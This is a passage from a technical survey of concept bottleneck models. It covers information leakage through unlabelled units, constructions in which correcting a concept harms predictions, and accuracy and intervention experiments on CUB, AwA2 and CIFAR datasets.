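The intervention loss does not guarantee localisation, because it is also zero when the two free bits copy C and U. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training favours localisation because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first, and reading a concept from the unit that corrections overwrite is simpler than learning a second copy of it elsewhere. The two-bit example does not include this preference, so the argument depends on how real networks train, which the experiments on corrections test.

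Critics of leakage object that people can no longer reconstruct a model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, whether or not it leaks. This reply confuses explaining the true answer with explaining the model's answer. An incomplete list cannot explain why a bird is a cardinal, but in a strict bottleneck the listed concepts fully determine the model's choice of "cardinal". Leakage improves accuracy but removes that property. Espinosa Zarlenga argues more persuasively that a partial explanation from an accurate model may be more useful than a complete one from a model that is often wrong.

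In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and penalise the mutual information between the input and the predicted concepts. This need not reduce accuracy if the penalty removes information irrelevant to the answer. The accuracy of their jointly trained soft model on CUB rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. But if the penalty removed everything except the true concepts, at most I(Y;C) bits about the answer would remain, so compression cannot make up for a missing concept.

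### A correction that breaks a right answer

A free bit can supply exactly the missing information in a form that depends on the model's own concept prediction. Let the answer now be U alone, and let C be an unrelated fair bit. The model predicts C wrongly with probability p. Its free bit is

Z = Ĉ xor U

where "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The label predictor answers Z xor Ĉ. The two copies of Ĉ cancel, so the answer is always U and the model is always right.

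Suppose C = 1 and U = 1 but the model predicts Ĉ = 0. Then Z = 1, and the model correctly answers 1 xor 0 = 1. If a person corrects Ĉ to 1, Z keeps its old value, so the answer becomes 1 xor 1 = 0, which is wrong. This happens whenever the concept prediction is wrong, so correcting every wrong prediction raises the error rate from zero to p.

In this model, neither the predicted concept Ĉ nor the free bit Z carries any information about the answer Y on its own, but together they determine it. Common tests that examine one unit at a time would therefore miss the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga describes one such test, which finds task leakage when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) exceeds I(Cᵢ;Y), but here both are zero. Ĉ and Z are also statistically independent, so even a perfect independence penalty would be zero.

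Localisation does detect the problem. The true concept has no bearing on the answer, so I(Y;C) = 0, but the predicted concept is worth a full bit to someone who has Z, so I(Y;Ĉ|Z) = 1. Sufficiency comes close to holding when errors are rare. It falls short by

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Binary entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event of probability p occurs. It is 0.47 bits when p is 10% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%.

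An intervention loss would favour Z = U as the free bit over Z = Ĉ xor U, because the lowest possible loss after correction is zero with Z = U and h(p) with Z = Ĉ xor U. A model could also update Z when a person corrects the concept, as Marcou and colleagues' design does. Z should move in the same direction as Ĉ when U is 0 and in the opposite direction when U is 1. These relationships cancel across the whole dataset, but their model predicts a separate covariance for each image, so it could in principle represent both.

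### Harm without an upper limit

Localisation fails in that example, but Verghese and colleagues proved in October 2026 that corrections can be harmful even when it holds, at least when sufficiency holds only approximately. They measure harm as the rise in average task loss when a person corrects the model's concept. For any nonzero shortfall in sufficiency, however small, and any amount of harm, however large, they can construct a model that stays within that shortfall and meets localisation exactly, yet correcting its concept causes more than that amount of harm.

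Their construction changes the answer from U to a number that depends on both bits:

Y = C + bU, with b greater than 1

The four combinations of C and U give the values 0, 1, b and b + 1. As before, Ĉ is wrong with probability p and the free bit is Z = Ĉ xor U. The label predictor computes

f(Ĉ, Z) = Ĉ + b(Ĉ xor Z)

Before the correction, Ĉ xor Z equals U, so the model always computes the large component, bU, correctly. Its only error comes from using Ĉ in place of C. When the concept prediction is wrong, the answer is off by 1, so the average squared error is p.

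After the correction, the model has the right value of C. But if the original prediction was wrong, C xor Z is the opposite of U, and the answer is off by b. The average squared error is now b²p, and the harm is

b²p − p = (b² − 1)p

With p = 1% and b = 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. Verghese and colleagues reach any chosen amount of harm by first making p small enough to bring the sufficiency shortfall, h(p), down to the required level, and then increasing b as needed.

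Localisation holds because Y now depends on C. Each value of Y corresponds to a single pair of bits, so the true concept provides one bit about Y. Given Z, the predicted concept also provides one bit, because Y and Z together determine Ĉ. Although the amounts are equal, the true concept reveals C, whereas the predicted concept, given Z, reveals U exactly and C only approximately.

Whether the harm from a correction can be "arbitrarily large" depends on how one measures error. In this construction the model is wrong with probability p both before and after the correction, so its accuracy does not change. However, the correction replaces a small error with a large one, which grows without limit as b increases. The harm is still modest relative to the spread of the answers, because the variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4 and so for large b the error after correction is about 4p times the variance. More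 generally, if a loss can never exceed 1, correcting this one concept cannot cause harm greater than p, because only the mispredicted cases change. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a model that becomes confidently wrong after a correction can still have a large loss.

The theorem conflicts less with the case for benign leakage than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga presents the two conditions as necessary, and also says that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because that depends on how the label predictor uses them. The construction shows how badly a label predictor can behave when both conditions hold almost perfectly, but not that training tends to produce such a predictor.

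The intervention loss covers only the case where every concept is corrected. At its ideal minimum, the model then makes the best use of all the available information, so correcting the whole list cannot hurt on average. But people will usually correct only a few concepts, and correcting "black wing" without also changing a related concept can produce a combination that did not occur in the label predictor's training. Verghese and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the concept list is complete.

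### Why data alone do not fix the unlabelled features

The xor examples need a label predictor with a hidden layer, but a linear one has a similar freedom. Write its scores as W_c ĉ + W_u u, where u is the vector of unlabelled units. Now add some mixture of the named concepts to those units, so that u′ = u + Aĉ for any matrix A. The scores stay the same if the weights on the named concepts change to compensate:

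W_c ĉ + W_u u = (W_c − W_u A) ĉ + W_u u′

Both versions make the same predictions and have the same task and concept losses, but they respond differently to corrections. In the earlier cardinal example, "red wing" has a weight of 2.0 for both the cardinal and the tanager, and discovered feature A has a weight of 1.0 for the cardinal and zero for the tanager. If feature A also includes twice the "red wing" value, the cardinal's weight for "red wing" can drop to zero without changing any score. But if a person then raises "red wing" from 0.9 to 1, only the tanager's score rises, whereas both scores rose equally before the change.

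Designers can narrow this choice with an independence penalty or an intervention loss, but the unlabelled units can still mix features with one another. If two units represent "has a crest" and "has a long tail", a linear label predictor can work equally well when one unit holds the sum of the two features and the other holds their difference. Corrections to the named concepts have the same effect either way, but a person who inspects the units would see two mixtures instead of two separate features.

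*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general limit on learning features from unlabelled data. If two or more independent, continuous features could have generated the data, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new features that have the same distribution and produce the same data, yet each new feature depends on all the old ones. The original set therefore cannot be identified from the data alone. A method could still succeed by exploiting additional structure in the data. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

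Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show which assumptions remove the ambiguity. Their method is to find every transformation that preserves the assumptions about the concepts, then every transformation that preserves the assumptions about how concepts produce the observed activations. Only transformations on both lists remain possible. Two sets of assumptions leave nothing worse than a change in the features' order or scale:

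- **Independence:** The concepts are independent, at most one has a normal distribution, and the activations are a linear mixture from which the concepts can be recovered. Without the condition on normal distributions, any rotation of the concepts could fit equally well.
- **Sparsity:** At most s concepts are active at once, the activations are a linear mixture of them, and no set of 2s concept directions contains one that the others could produce.

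These guarantees assume unlimited data. The sparsity result resembles how a sparse autoencoder works, but the usual autoencoder does not enforce the condition on directions, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

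A more recent paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the features that change from run to run are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Although the unstable features did not recur individually, together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Each run seems to have divided this shared region differently.

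Labelling some concepts does not fully determine the others. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) examines models that generate data from labelled and unlabelled codes. If the model reproduces the joint distribution of the data and the labels, changing an unlabelled code does not affect the labelled properties, but changing a labelled code may also affect unlabelled properties. Similarly, in the xor model, changing Z affects only U, while changing Ĉ with Z fixed also flips the decoded value of U. Labelling the remaining properties would remove the ambiguity.

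Class labels may also help. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) recovers hidden concepts that vary between classes, without assuming a linear mixture or a particular distribution. But some concepts remained entangled across classes in its experiments.

### When a missing concept is related to the named ones

Real concepts often depend on one another, so the named ones can partly substitute for a missing one. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) derive the best accuracy a model can reach from named concepts alone when all concepts are normally distributed and a yes-or-no answer depends on their weighted sum.

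The simplest case has one named concept c and one missing concept u, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer is yes when c + u is positive, and the correlation between the two is ρ. Their formula then reduces to

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan( (1 + ρ) / √(1 − ρ²) )

If the concepts are unrelated, c alone gives 75% accuracy. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 83%, because a high value of c suggests a high value of u. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 67%, because the two tend to cancel. A model with both concepts would always be right, so the unlabelled part can recover from 17 to 33 percentage points, depending on the correlation, even though the missing concept and its weight stay the same.

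The unlabelled unit could represent u − ρc, the part of u that c does not predict, instead of u itself. The label predictor could then rebuild the sum c + u as (1 + ρ)c + (u − ρc). An independence penalty favours this version because the unit is then uncorrelated with c. But u − ρc is harder to name than u, and using it makes corrections overshoot. If a person raises c by 1 to its true value while the unlabelled unit stays fixed, the sum rises by 1 + ρ instead of 1.

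Missing concepts can also distort the named ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues use "frustration" for cases where the relationships among three concepts conflict. In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with the intensity of the sentiment. In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models predicted both the answer and their named concepts less accurately when a missing concept caused such a conflict. The accuracy of ordinary networks did not differ significantly between these datasets and those in which the missing concept reinforced the named ones.

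They also tested the idea on sarcastic headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. Adding the missing concept to the named list reduced their measure of conflict between the other two concepts, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.049 in both tasks). The added concept had labels in both tasks, so these tests don't show whether a discovered feature would reduce the conflict in the same way.

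## Accuracy experiments with complete and incomplete concept lists

Shortening the concept list can reduce a strict bottleneck's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and adding 20 unlabelled units can recover most or all of that loss. With a complete list, the strict bottleneck is about as accurate as an ordinary network, so there is little to recover. But some of the loss usually attributed to missing concepts comes from errors in predicting the remaining ones.

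### Twenty extra units

In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues compared models with and without an unlabelled part on the complete and incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2. Their own hybrid has 20 unlabelled yes-or-no units. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly before anyone corrected a concept, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
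|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Hybrid without intervention loss | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Hybrid with intervention loss | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

On AwA2 with nine concepts, the ordinary network beats the hard bottleneck by 24.3 points, and the full hybrid closes all but 0.7 points of that gap. On CUB with 22 concepts, the hybrid beats the hard bottleneck by 20.3 points and the ordinary network by 3.4. With complete concept lists, it gains only 2.2 points over the hard bottleneck on CUB and 0.5 on AwA2.

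The stochastic bottleneck, an earlier design, models how the named concepts vary together but has no unlabelled units. It beats the hard bottleneck by about one point on the short CUB list and by 0.2 points on the short AwA2 list, so better modelling of the named concepts explains little of the hybrid's gain. The intervention loss adds 3.8 points on the short CUB list and nothing on the short AwA2 list.

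The ordinary network is a weak benchmark on the short CUB list. Marcou and colleagues gave its hidden layer 20 more units than there were concepts, which makes 132 units for the complete list and only 42 for the short one. The network never uses the concept labels, so the smaller layer may be why its accuracy falls from 68.6% to 64.8%. It is still a useful comparison for the hybrid, which has the same number of units but ties some of them to named concepts. On the short list, the network scores 64.8% with 42 unnamed units, and the hybrid without the intervention loss scores 64.4% with 22 named units and 20 unnamed ones. Tying more than half of the units to labels therefore barely lowers accuracy, even though the hybrid's units are yes-or-no and the network's are graded.

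Concept embedding models recover about as much accuracy as the hybrid without the intervention loss, but they need a larger label predictor. Each concept is a vector of 16 numbers, so 22 concepts supply 352 numbers, and a linear predictor for 200 species needs 70,400 weights. The hybrid's predictor needs 8,400 weights and the hard bottleneck's needs 4,400. The hybrid must also predict its covariance matrix, however.

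### Missing concepts and mispredicted concepts

Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true concept values. Its shortfall from 100% accuracy is the accuracy a hard bottleneck loses because concepts are missing, and the further drop to the hard bottleneck's accuracy comes from predicting the concepts from a photograph and rounding them.

| Concept list | Accuracy from true concepts | Hard bottleneck | Cost of missing concepts | Cost of prediction |
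|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 100 | 69.6 | 0 | 30.4 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 84.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 | 37.0 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 100 | 92.3 | 0 | 7.7 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.2 | 68.2 | 23.8 | 8.0 |

Errors in predicting the concepts lower accuracy more than twice as much as missing concepts do on the short CUB list, but on the short AwA2 list the missing concepts lower it three times as much as the prediction errors.

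Missing concepts reduce accuracy on CUB because some species have identical concept values on the short list. A linear classifier can in principle assign a different species to each distinct profile of ones and zeros, so it should fail only where species share a profile. If the species are equally common and the classifier is close to its best, 84.9% accuracy means that the 200 species have about 170 distinct profiles.

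Small errors in predicting concepts add up to a large loss of accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, found that hard models get 96% of CUB's 112 concepts right. If errors were independent, all 112 would be right for only about 1% of birds. The models still name the species correctly 72–73% of the time, because a long list is redundant and the correct concepts can outweigh the wrong ones. A list of 22 is less redundant, so prediction errors do more damage. Shortening the CUB list lowers the hard bottleneck's accuracy by 21.8 points, 15.1 from shared profiles and 6.7 from the greater effect of prediction errors. On AwA2, shared profiles account for nearly all of the 24.1-point drop.

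Rounding probably accounts for little of the accuracy lost by using predicted concepts instead of true ones. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a label predictor on the true values of the same 22 CUB concepts and then gave it unrounded probabilities at test time. It scored 47.6%, almost the same as the hard bottleneck. However, this predictor was trained only on ones and zeros, so one trained on probabilities might do better.

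On AwA2, the hybrid's 91.8% accuracy is well above the 76.2% that the nine true concepts allow, so its extra units must carry information that is missing from the list. On CUB, its 68.2% is below the 84.9% that the true concepts allow, so the extra units could have produced the hybrid's whole gain by giving the label predictor a second, more reliable reading of the 22 listed concepts. However, the hybrid's accuracy passes 90% once a person has corrected all 22, which is evidence that the extra units also hold information missing from the list.

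### How accuracy changes with the length of the list

Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of CUB concepts and measured the accuracy of soft bottleneck models with no unlabelled part. Accuracy falls when the list is short, most of all in models whose training limits leakage, such as independently trained ones. The other models can make up for some of the missing concepts through leakage.

Alshami and colleagues found an extreme case in PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with labelled object parts. It has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts is right only about 12% of the time. Hard bottlenecks score 9–10%, so almost all of their loss comes from missing concepts. Soft bottlenecks score 71–75%, close to the ordinary network's 77%. They have no separate unlabelled component, so about 60 points of their accuracy must come from information that the concept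 labels do not contain. Both kinds of model predict at least 98% of the concepts correctly, so a designer who checked only concept and task accuracy would prefer the soft ones without noticing this leakage.

The number of concepts is a poor measure of completeness. Pascal-Part, another dataset with labelled parts, has four concepts for every class, while CUB has roughly one for every two classes. Yet hard bottlenecks reach only 52–70% accuracy on Pascal-Part, compared with 89% for an ordinary network, and match the ordinary network's 73% on CUB. CUB's labels were constructed to give each species a unique combination of concepts, which matters more than the number of concepts.

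Adding more unlabelled units need not make predictions of the named concepts less accurate. On the short CUB list, Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid with 500 unlabelled units and an intervention loss scored 73.3%, nearly 26 points more than the independently trained bottleneck. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. The hybrid also scored higher than the 68.2% that Marcou and colleagues reported with 20 units, but the experiments also differed in image size and other ways, so the extra 480 units may not explain the improvement.

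### Replacing named concepts with discovered ones

Sawada and Nakamura's 2022 bird model already had more discovered units than named ones. Later designs built on CLIP make it easier to exchange one kind for the other. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, a phrase such as "yellow throat" can define a concept's direction in that space. A discovered feature is another direction in the same space, learned from the images.

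Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a list of named directions and add free ones. Each training step has two passes:

1. The first pass adjusts the label predictor's weights on the named concepts, using those concepts alone.
2. The second pass freezes these weights and adjusts the free directions and their weights to reduce the remaining error.

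The method then turns the free directions, one at a time, into concepts close to words from a large candidate list. It uses two free directions per class, up to 64 in total (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *ANYBOTTLE*).

In their 2025 conference paper *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu instead fix the total number of directions. By default, half come from phrases that a language model wrote about each class, and the model learns the other half during training. They compared their model with earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Shang and colleagues' figures come from their own paper.

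| Model | Part learned without labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | None | 84.5 | 56.0 |
| PCBM-h | A residual with one number per class | 87.6 | 69.9 |
| Shang and colleagues | Free directions, later matched to words | 88.0 | 67.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Half of all directions | 88.0 | 68.4 |
| Linear predictor on the whole embedding | Everything | 88.8 | 70.1 |

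On CIFAR-100, the residual in PCBM-h recovers all but 0.2 points of the post-hoc bottleneck's loss. This is unsurprising, because the residual is a linear predictor on the whole embedding and could match the last row without the concepts. Better names also help, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. LaBo, a model in the same comparison that selects named concepts from a language model's descriptions, scores 65.2% with no unlabelled part, 9.2 points above the post-hoc bottleneck.

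Liu and colleagues also varied the share of discovered directions while keeping the total fixed. This is the most direct test of how accuracy depends on the split between named concepts and discovered directions. The figures below are averages over ten datasets, on which a linear predictor using the whole embedding scores 87.1%.

| Share of directions discovered | 5 directions per class | 20 directions per class |
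|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| 40% | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| 60% | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| 80% | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| 100% | 86.8 | 87.2 |

Replacing two of the five named concepts in each class with discovered features raises accuracy to 85.5%, while quadrupling the number of named concepts raises it to 84.9%. The first replacements help most, particularly when the named concepts are poor. With five concepts per class picked at random from the language model's suggestions, accuracy is 81.0%, and replacing one of the five raises it to 84.0%.

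Accuracy is always highest when every direction is discovered, so a designer who considered only accuracy would keep no named concepts. A designer would need another reason to keep them, such as the ability to read and correct them.

These gains can occur even when the named concepts leave out no information. Five directions for each of CUB's 200 species make 1,000 directions, but the CLIP embedding has only 768 numbers. If the named directions span the embedding space, their values determine the entire embedding, so a discovered direction adds no information. Any difference in accuracy must then come from how training finds the weights, including the penalty that keeps them sparse. On a dataset with seven classes, such as the skin lesions in HAM10000, five directions per class make only 35, so they do discard information.

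### Bottlenecks with no named concepts

A bottleneck can also consist entirely of discovered features. Alshami and colleagues tested five such models, several of which use sparse autoencoders with thousands of features. DN-CBM has 6,144 features, but only 1,257 were ever active on CUB's test images, with about 615 active per image. CFM has 8,192 features, of which 6,545 were active at least once but only 95 per image. The total number of features is therefore a poor guide to how many a person would have to read to follow one prediction.

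The five models' accuracies ranged from about 40% to 97% across datasets. These results do not show whether discovered features are better than named concepts, because most of the five models use larger pretrained image encoders than the named-concept models in the same study.

Alshami and colleagues also deleted features in order of their effect on the correct class's score. For most models, accuracy fell sharply after a few deletions, which suggests that most of the dictionary is unnecessary for any one class. Stammer and colleagues make the stronger claim that a small discovered vocabulary can be as expressive as a much larger one. Their method, AnyBottle, selects from an autoencoder's 8,192 features and trains the small bottleneck to imitate an ordinary "teacher" network.

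1. A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the features selected so far. The part it fails to predict is the error, R.
2. The method takes the images with the largest errors and finds regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. It makes a shortlist of features that are active in those regions.
4. It adds the feature j with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the feature's values across all images. A high score means that the feature varies with the remaining error.
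5. It retrains the label predictor and repeats the process until the accuracy gap closes or further features stop helping.

The next table shows how many features this procedure kept and how the resulting accuracy differed from the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns give the results when Stammer and colleagues chose features at random instead. Accuracy here is the average of the per-class accuracies.

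| Dataset | Classes | Features kept | Difference from teacher | Features kept, random choice | Difference from teacher, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

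The small vocabularies match the teacher closely on everyday images, but the number of features needed depends on the task. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion takes more features than classifying 102 kinds of flower. On skin lesions, the bottleneck scored 2.2 points below the teacher when the autoencoder was first adjusted to the teacher's outputs on that task, and 12.4 points below without this step, so the general-purpose dictionary did not already contain the features the bottleneck needed.

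Rounding lowers accuracy much less here than with a short named list, because the method can add features to compensate. With yes-or-no features, the vocabulary grew from 34 to 90 features on Imagenette and from 166 to 335 on Flowers-102. Accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the teacher's on every dataset except the skin lesions, where it was 4.6 points lower.

The method also works on text. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, about 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear predictor using 31,477 features. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify a sentence's role in a medical abstract, 100 features gave 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for 25,893 features.

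Those results used a teacher trained for the task. When the teacher was a small language model prompted to name the topic, AnyBottle stopped at 30 features and reached 70.5% accuracy on AG News, while a linear predictor on all 9,710 active features reached 88.3%. The dictionary contained enough information for higher accuracy, but AnyBottle selected features to explain the teacher's outputs.

### Equal accuracy from different features

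In the AnyBottle experiment, bottlenecks built from randomly chosen features came within 1.4 points of the teacher's accuracy on five of the six image datasets, though they needed more features. Many different sets of features can therefore support similar accuracy, so a high score is weak evidence that any particular feature represents something important to the task.

Accuracy also doesn't show how much a hybrid model relies on its named concepts rather than its unlabelled units. On AwA2 with nine concepts, Marcou and colleagues' hybrid scores 91.9% without the intervention loss and 91.8% with it, yet the version with the loss responds more strongly when a person corrects a concept. Predictions based only on the true values of the nine concepts can reach at most 76.2%, so the unlabelled units must account for at least some of both scores. The named concepts could contribute anything from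 none of the answer to most of it.

A bottleneck can also match its teacher's accuracy with the wrong features. Stammer and colleagues point out that AnyBottle selects features based on agreement with the teacher. If the teacher recognises a boat by the water around it, a compact bottleneck can reach the same accuracy with a feature for water.

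## Intervention experiments: whether correcting a named concept still changes the answer

When a hybrid model has many unlabelled units, correcting every named concept can leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged. Training the model on corrected concepts makes it respond to corrections again, even with 500 unlabelled units. Even after this training, correcting only some of the concepts is not always safe, and corrections can fail on images unlike those in the training data.

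### The intervention curve

To test whether named concepts influence the answer, researchers correct more and more of them and measure the model's task accuracy each time. The intervention curve plots this accuracy against the fraction of concepts corrected. In most experiments, researchers choose the concepts at random. On CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga corrects a whole group at each step, such as all the bill colours, so correcting all 22 concepts takes seven steps.

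The left end of the curve is the model's ordinary accuracy, and the right end is its accuracy when every named concept is correct. For the short CUB list, a linear classifier that sees only the true concepts reaches 84.9%. A strict bottleneck with a linear label predictor should end near that figure, because full correction replaces all of the predictor's inputs. A hybrid that starts well below 84.9% and ends above it must be combining the corrected concepts with information from its unlabelled part.

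A flat curve is harder to interpret because the label predictor may be ignoring the named concepts, or the model may have already predicted them correctly. On the short AwA2 list, Marcou and colleagues' hybrid starts at 91.8% accuracy and predicts the nine concepts with a mean AUC of 99.1%, so there are few concept errors to correct. CUB is a better test because mispredicted concepts reduce its models' accuracy much more.

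If accuracy rises as more named concepts are corrected, those concepts influence the answer, but the rise doesn't show what the unlabelled units mean. Mixing the unlabelled units with one another need not change the effect of any correction, so accuracy can rise in the same way whether those units are clear features or mixtures.

The curve also averages over many images and many random choices of concept, so a steady rise can hide individual corrections that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

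### Twenty unlabelled units or 500

In October 2026, Marcou and colleagues tested whether a larger unlabelled part weakens corrections. They trained their hybrid on the short CUB list with either 20 or 500 unlabelled yes-or-no units, and each size with and without the intervention loss, which is the task error under full correction.

Without the intervention loss, correcting more concepts made the 20-unit model more accurate but hardly changed the 500-unit model's accuracy. With the loss, both models' accuracy rose strongly along similar curves and eventually passed 84.9%, the accuracy possible with the true concepts alone.

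Concept prediction does not explain the difference, because mean concept AUC followed a similar path in all the models as corrections accumulated. The 500-unit model without the loss predicted the concepts about as well as the others but made little use of them. It could also predict the species from its 500 unlabelled units, and nothing in its training favoured the named concepts over those units. The design also updates the unlabelled units when a person corrects a concept, but the curve still stayed flat.

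The experiment compares only two sizes on one dataset, so it does not show how many unlabelled units a model can have before corrections become less effective. It also does not show how much the shared update contributes, because no model keeps its unlabelled units fixed during a correction.

With the default 20 units, the intervention loss also made the hybrid more responsive to corrections on the short AwA2 list, though the difference was smaller than on CUB. On the short CUB list, the hybrid with the loss was more accurate than a concept embedding model after only a few corrections, which is the more likely situation in practice. The concept embedding model was slightly more accurate once every concept was correct.

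On both versions of CUB, the hybrid's updates to related concepts raised its mean concept AUC above that of the concept embedding model. On AwA2, the hybrid's AUC fell slightly after the first few corrections, then recovered. The stochastic bottleneck, which has no unlabelled units, showed a similar dip on the complete AwA2 list, so the hybrid's unlabelled units are probably not the only cause. Even with all 85 AwA2 concepts corrected, the hybrid stayed below the 100% that a linear classifier reaches from the true concepts.

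### Two opposite results from 2022

Earlier experiments had produced opposite results on whether hybrids respond to corrections. In the paper that introduced concept embedding models, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections had little effect on a hybrid's accuracy. The hybrid was highly accurate before any corrections, but ordinary bottleneck models overtook it after several. Representing the concepts as logits instead of probabilities made no difference.

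They also tried deliberately wrong corrections, setting concepts to the opposite of their true values. The concept embedding model withstood a few such mistakes before losing accuracy, but the hybrid did not deteriorate in this way. Together with the hybrid's weak response to true values, this suggests that its label predictor made little use of the named concepts, rather than that it was robust to errors.

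In the same year, Havasi and colleagues reported that adding an unlabelled part to a concept bottleneck model was fully compatible with correcting its named concepts. In one task, models used concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a hospital patient's early warning score, which rises as vital signs become more abnormal. Hybrids trained on part of the concept list had intervention curves that overlapped completely with those of a strict bottleneck trained on all of it. On CUB, corrections were less effective in the hybrids with only one or two concept groups, but the hybrids quickly caught up as the number of groups grew.

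The two hybrids differed in size. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave theirs as many units as the concept embedding model used to represent all its concepts, at 16 numbers per concept. For CUB's 112 concepts, that makes 1,792 units, of which 1,680 are unlabelled and can take graded values. Havasi and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no units on CUB and 20 for the hospital task.

The two 2022 studies also trained their models differently. The task term in Havasi and colleagues' objective uses the true concepts rather than the model's predictions, so their label predictor learned from correct concepts throughout training, much as it would with an intervention loss. Marcou and colleagues later found that both the number of units and the loss matter, so the two results need not conflict.

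### Which models stay correctable

Espinosa Zarlenga compared a wider range of models that let extra information reach the label predictor. With the short CUB list, three kinds responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage, or better:

- concept embedding models trained with random interventions
- probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which represent each concept by a distribution over vectors and also train with random interventions
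- hybrids with only a few unlabelled units.

The curves stayed flat or fell for other models, including jointly trained bottlenecks that pass logits, hybrids with 500 unlabelled units, and concept embedding models trained without random interventions.

With all 112 concepts, corrections improved every model. However, the models that had failed on the short list still gained less than the independent bottleneck, and the concept embedding model without random interventions gained very little. A designer who tested only on a complete list could therefore choose a model that stops responding to corrections when concepts are missing, which is when a hybrid is most useful. The much larger hybrid from 2022 hardly responded even with all 112 concepts.

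Soft bottlenecks without a separate unlabelled part have a different problem, because correcting a concept can erase other information stored in its unit. A hybrid keeps that information because it is stored in separate units. Havasi and colleagues found that the accuracy of jointly trained soft models fell quickly as concepts were corrected, even with complete concept lists. Adding an intervention loss does not necessarily prevent this. On AwA2 with nine concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's jointly trained soft models with the loss were initially more accurate than the independent bottleneck, but they lost accuracy as more concepts were corrected.

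### Why training on corrections helps

In ordinary joint training, the encoder computes both a named unit and an unlabelled copy of it from the same photograph, so the task loss does not clearly favour the named one. The intervention loss favours the named unit because intervention sets it to the true value, even when the encoder has predicted that value wrongly.

To test how far the intervention loss alone can shape a network, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned the 22 CUB concepts to 22 units in the next-to-last layer of an ordinary network. There was no concept loss, so only the intervention loss connected those units to the concepts.

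The network became correctable, and the 22 units came to predict their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 94% for models trained with a concept loss. This supports the hypothesis that training favours the simpler solution of using the units that corrections overwrite.

Training the 500-unit hybrid with the same loss made it respond strongly to concept corrections without lowering its task or concept accuracy. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent bottleneck was with every concept corrected. Adding the loss to a concept embedding model increased training time by about 10%.

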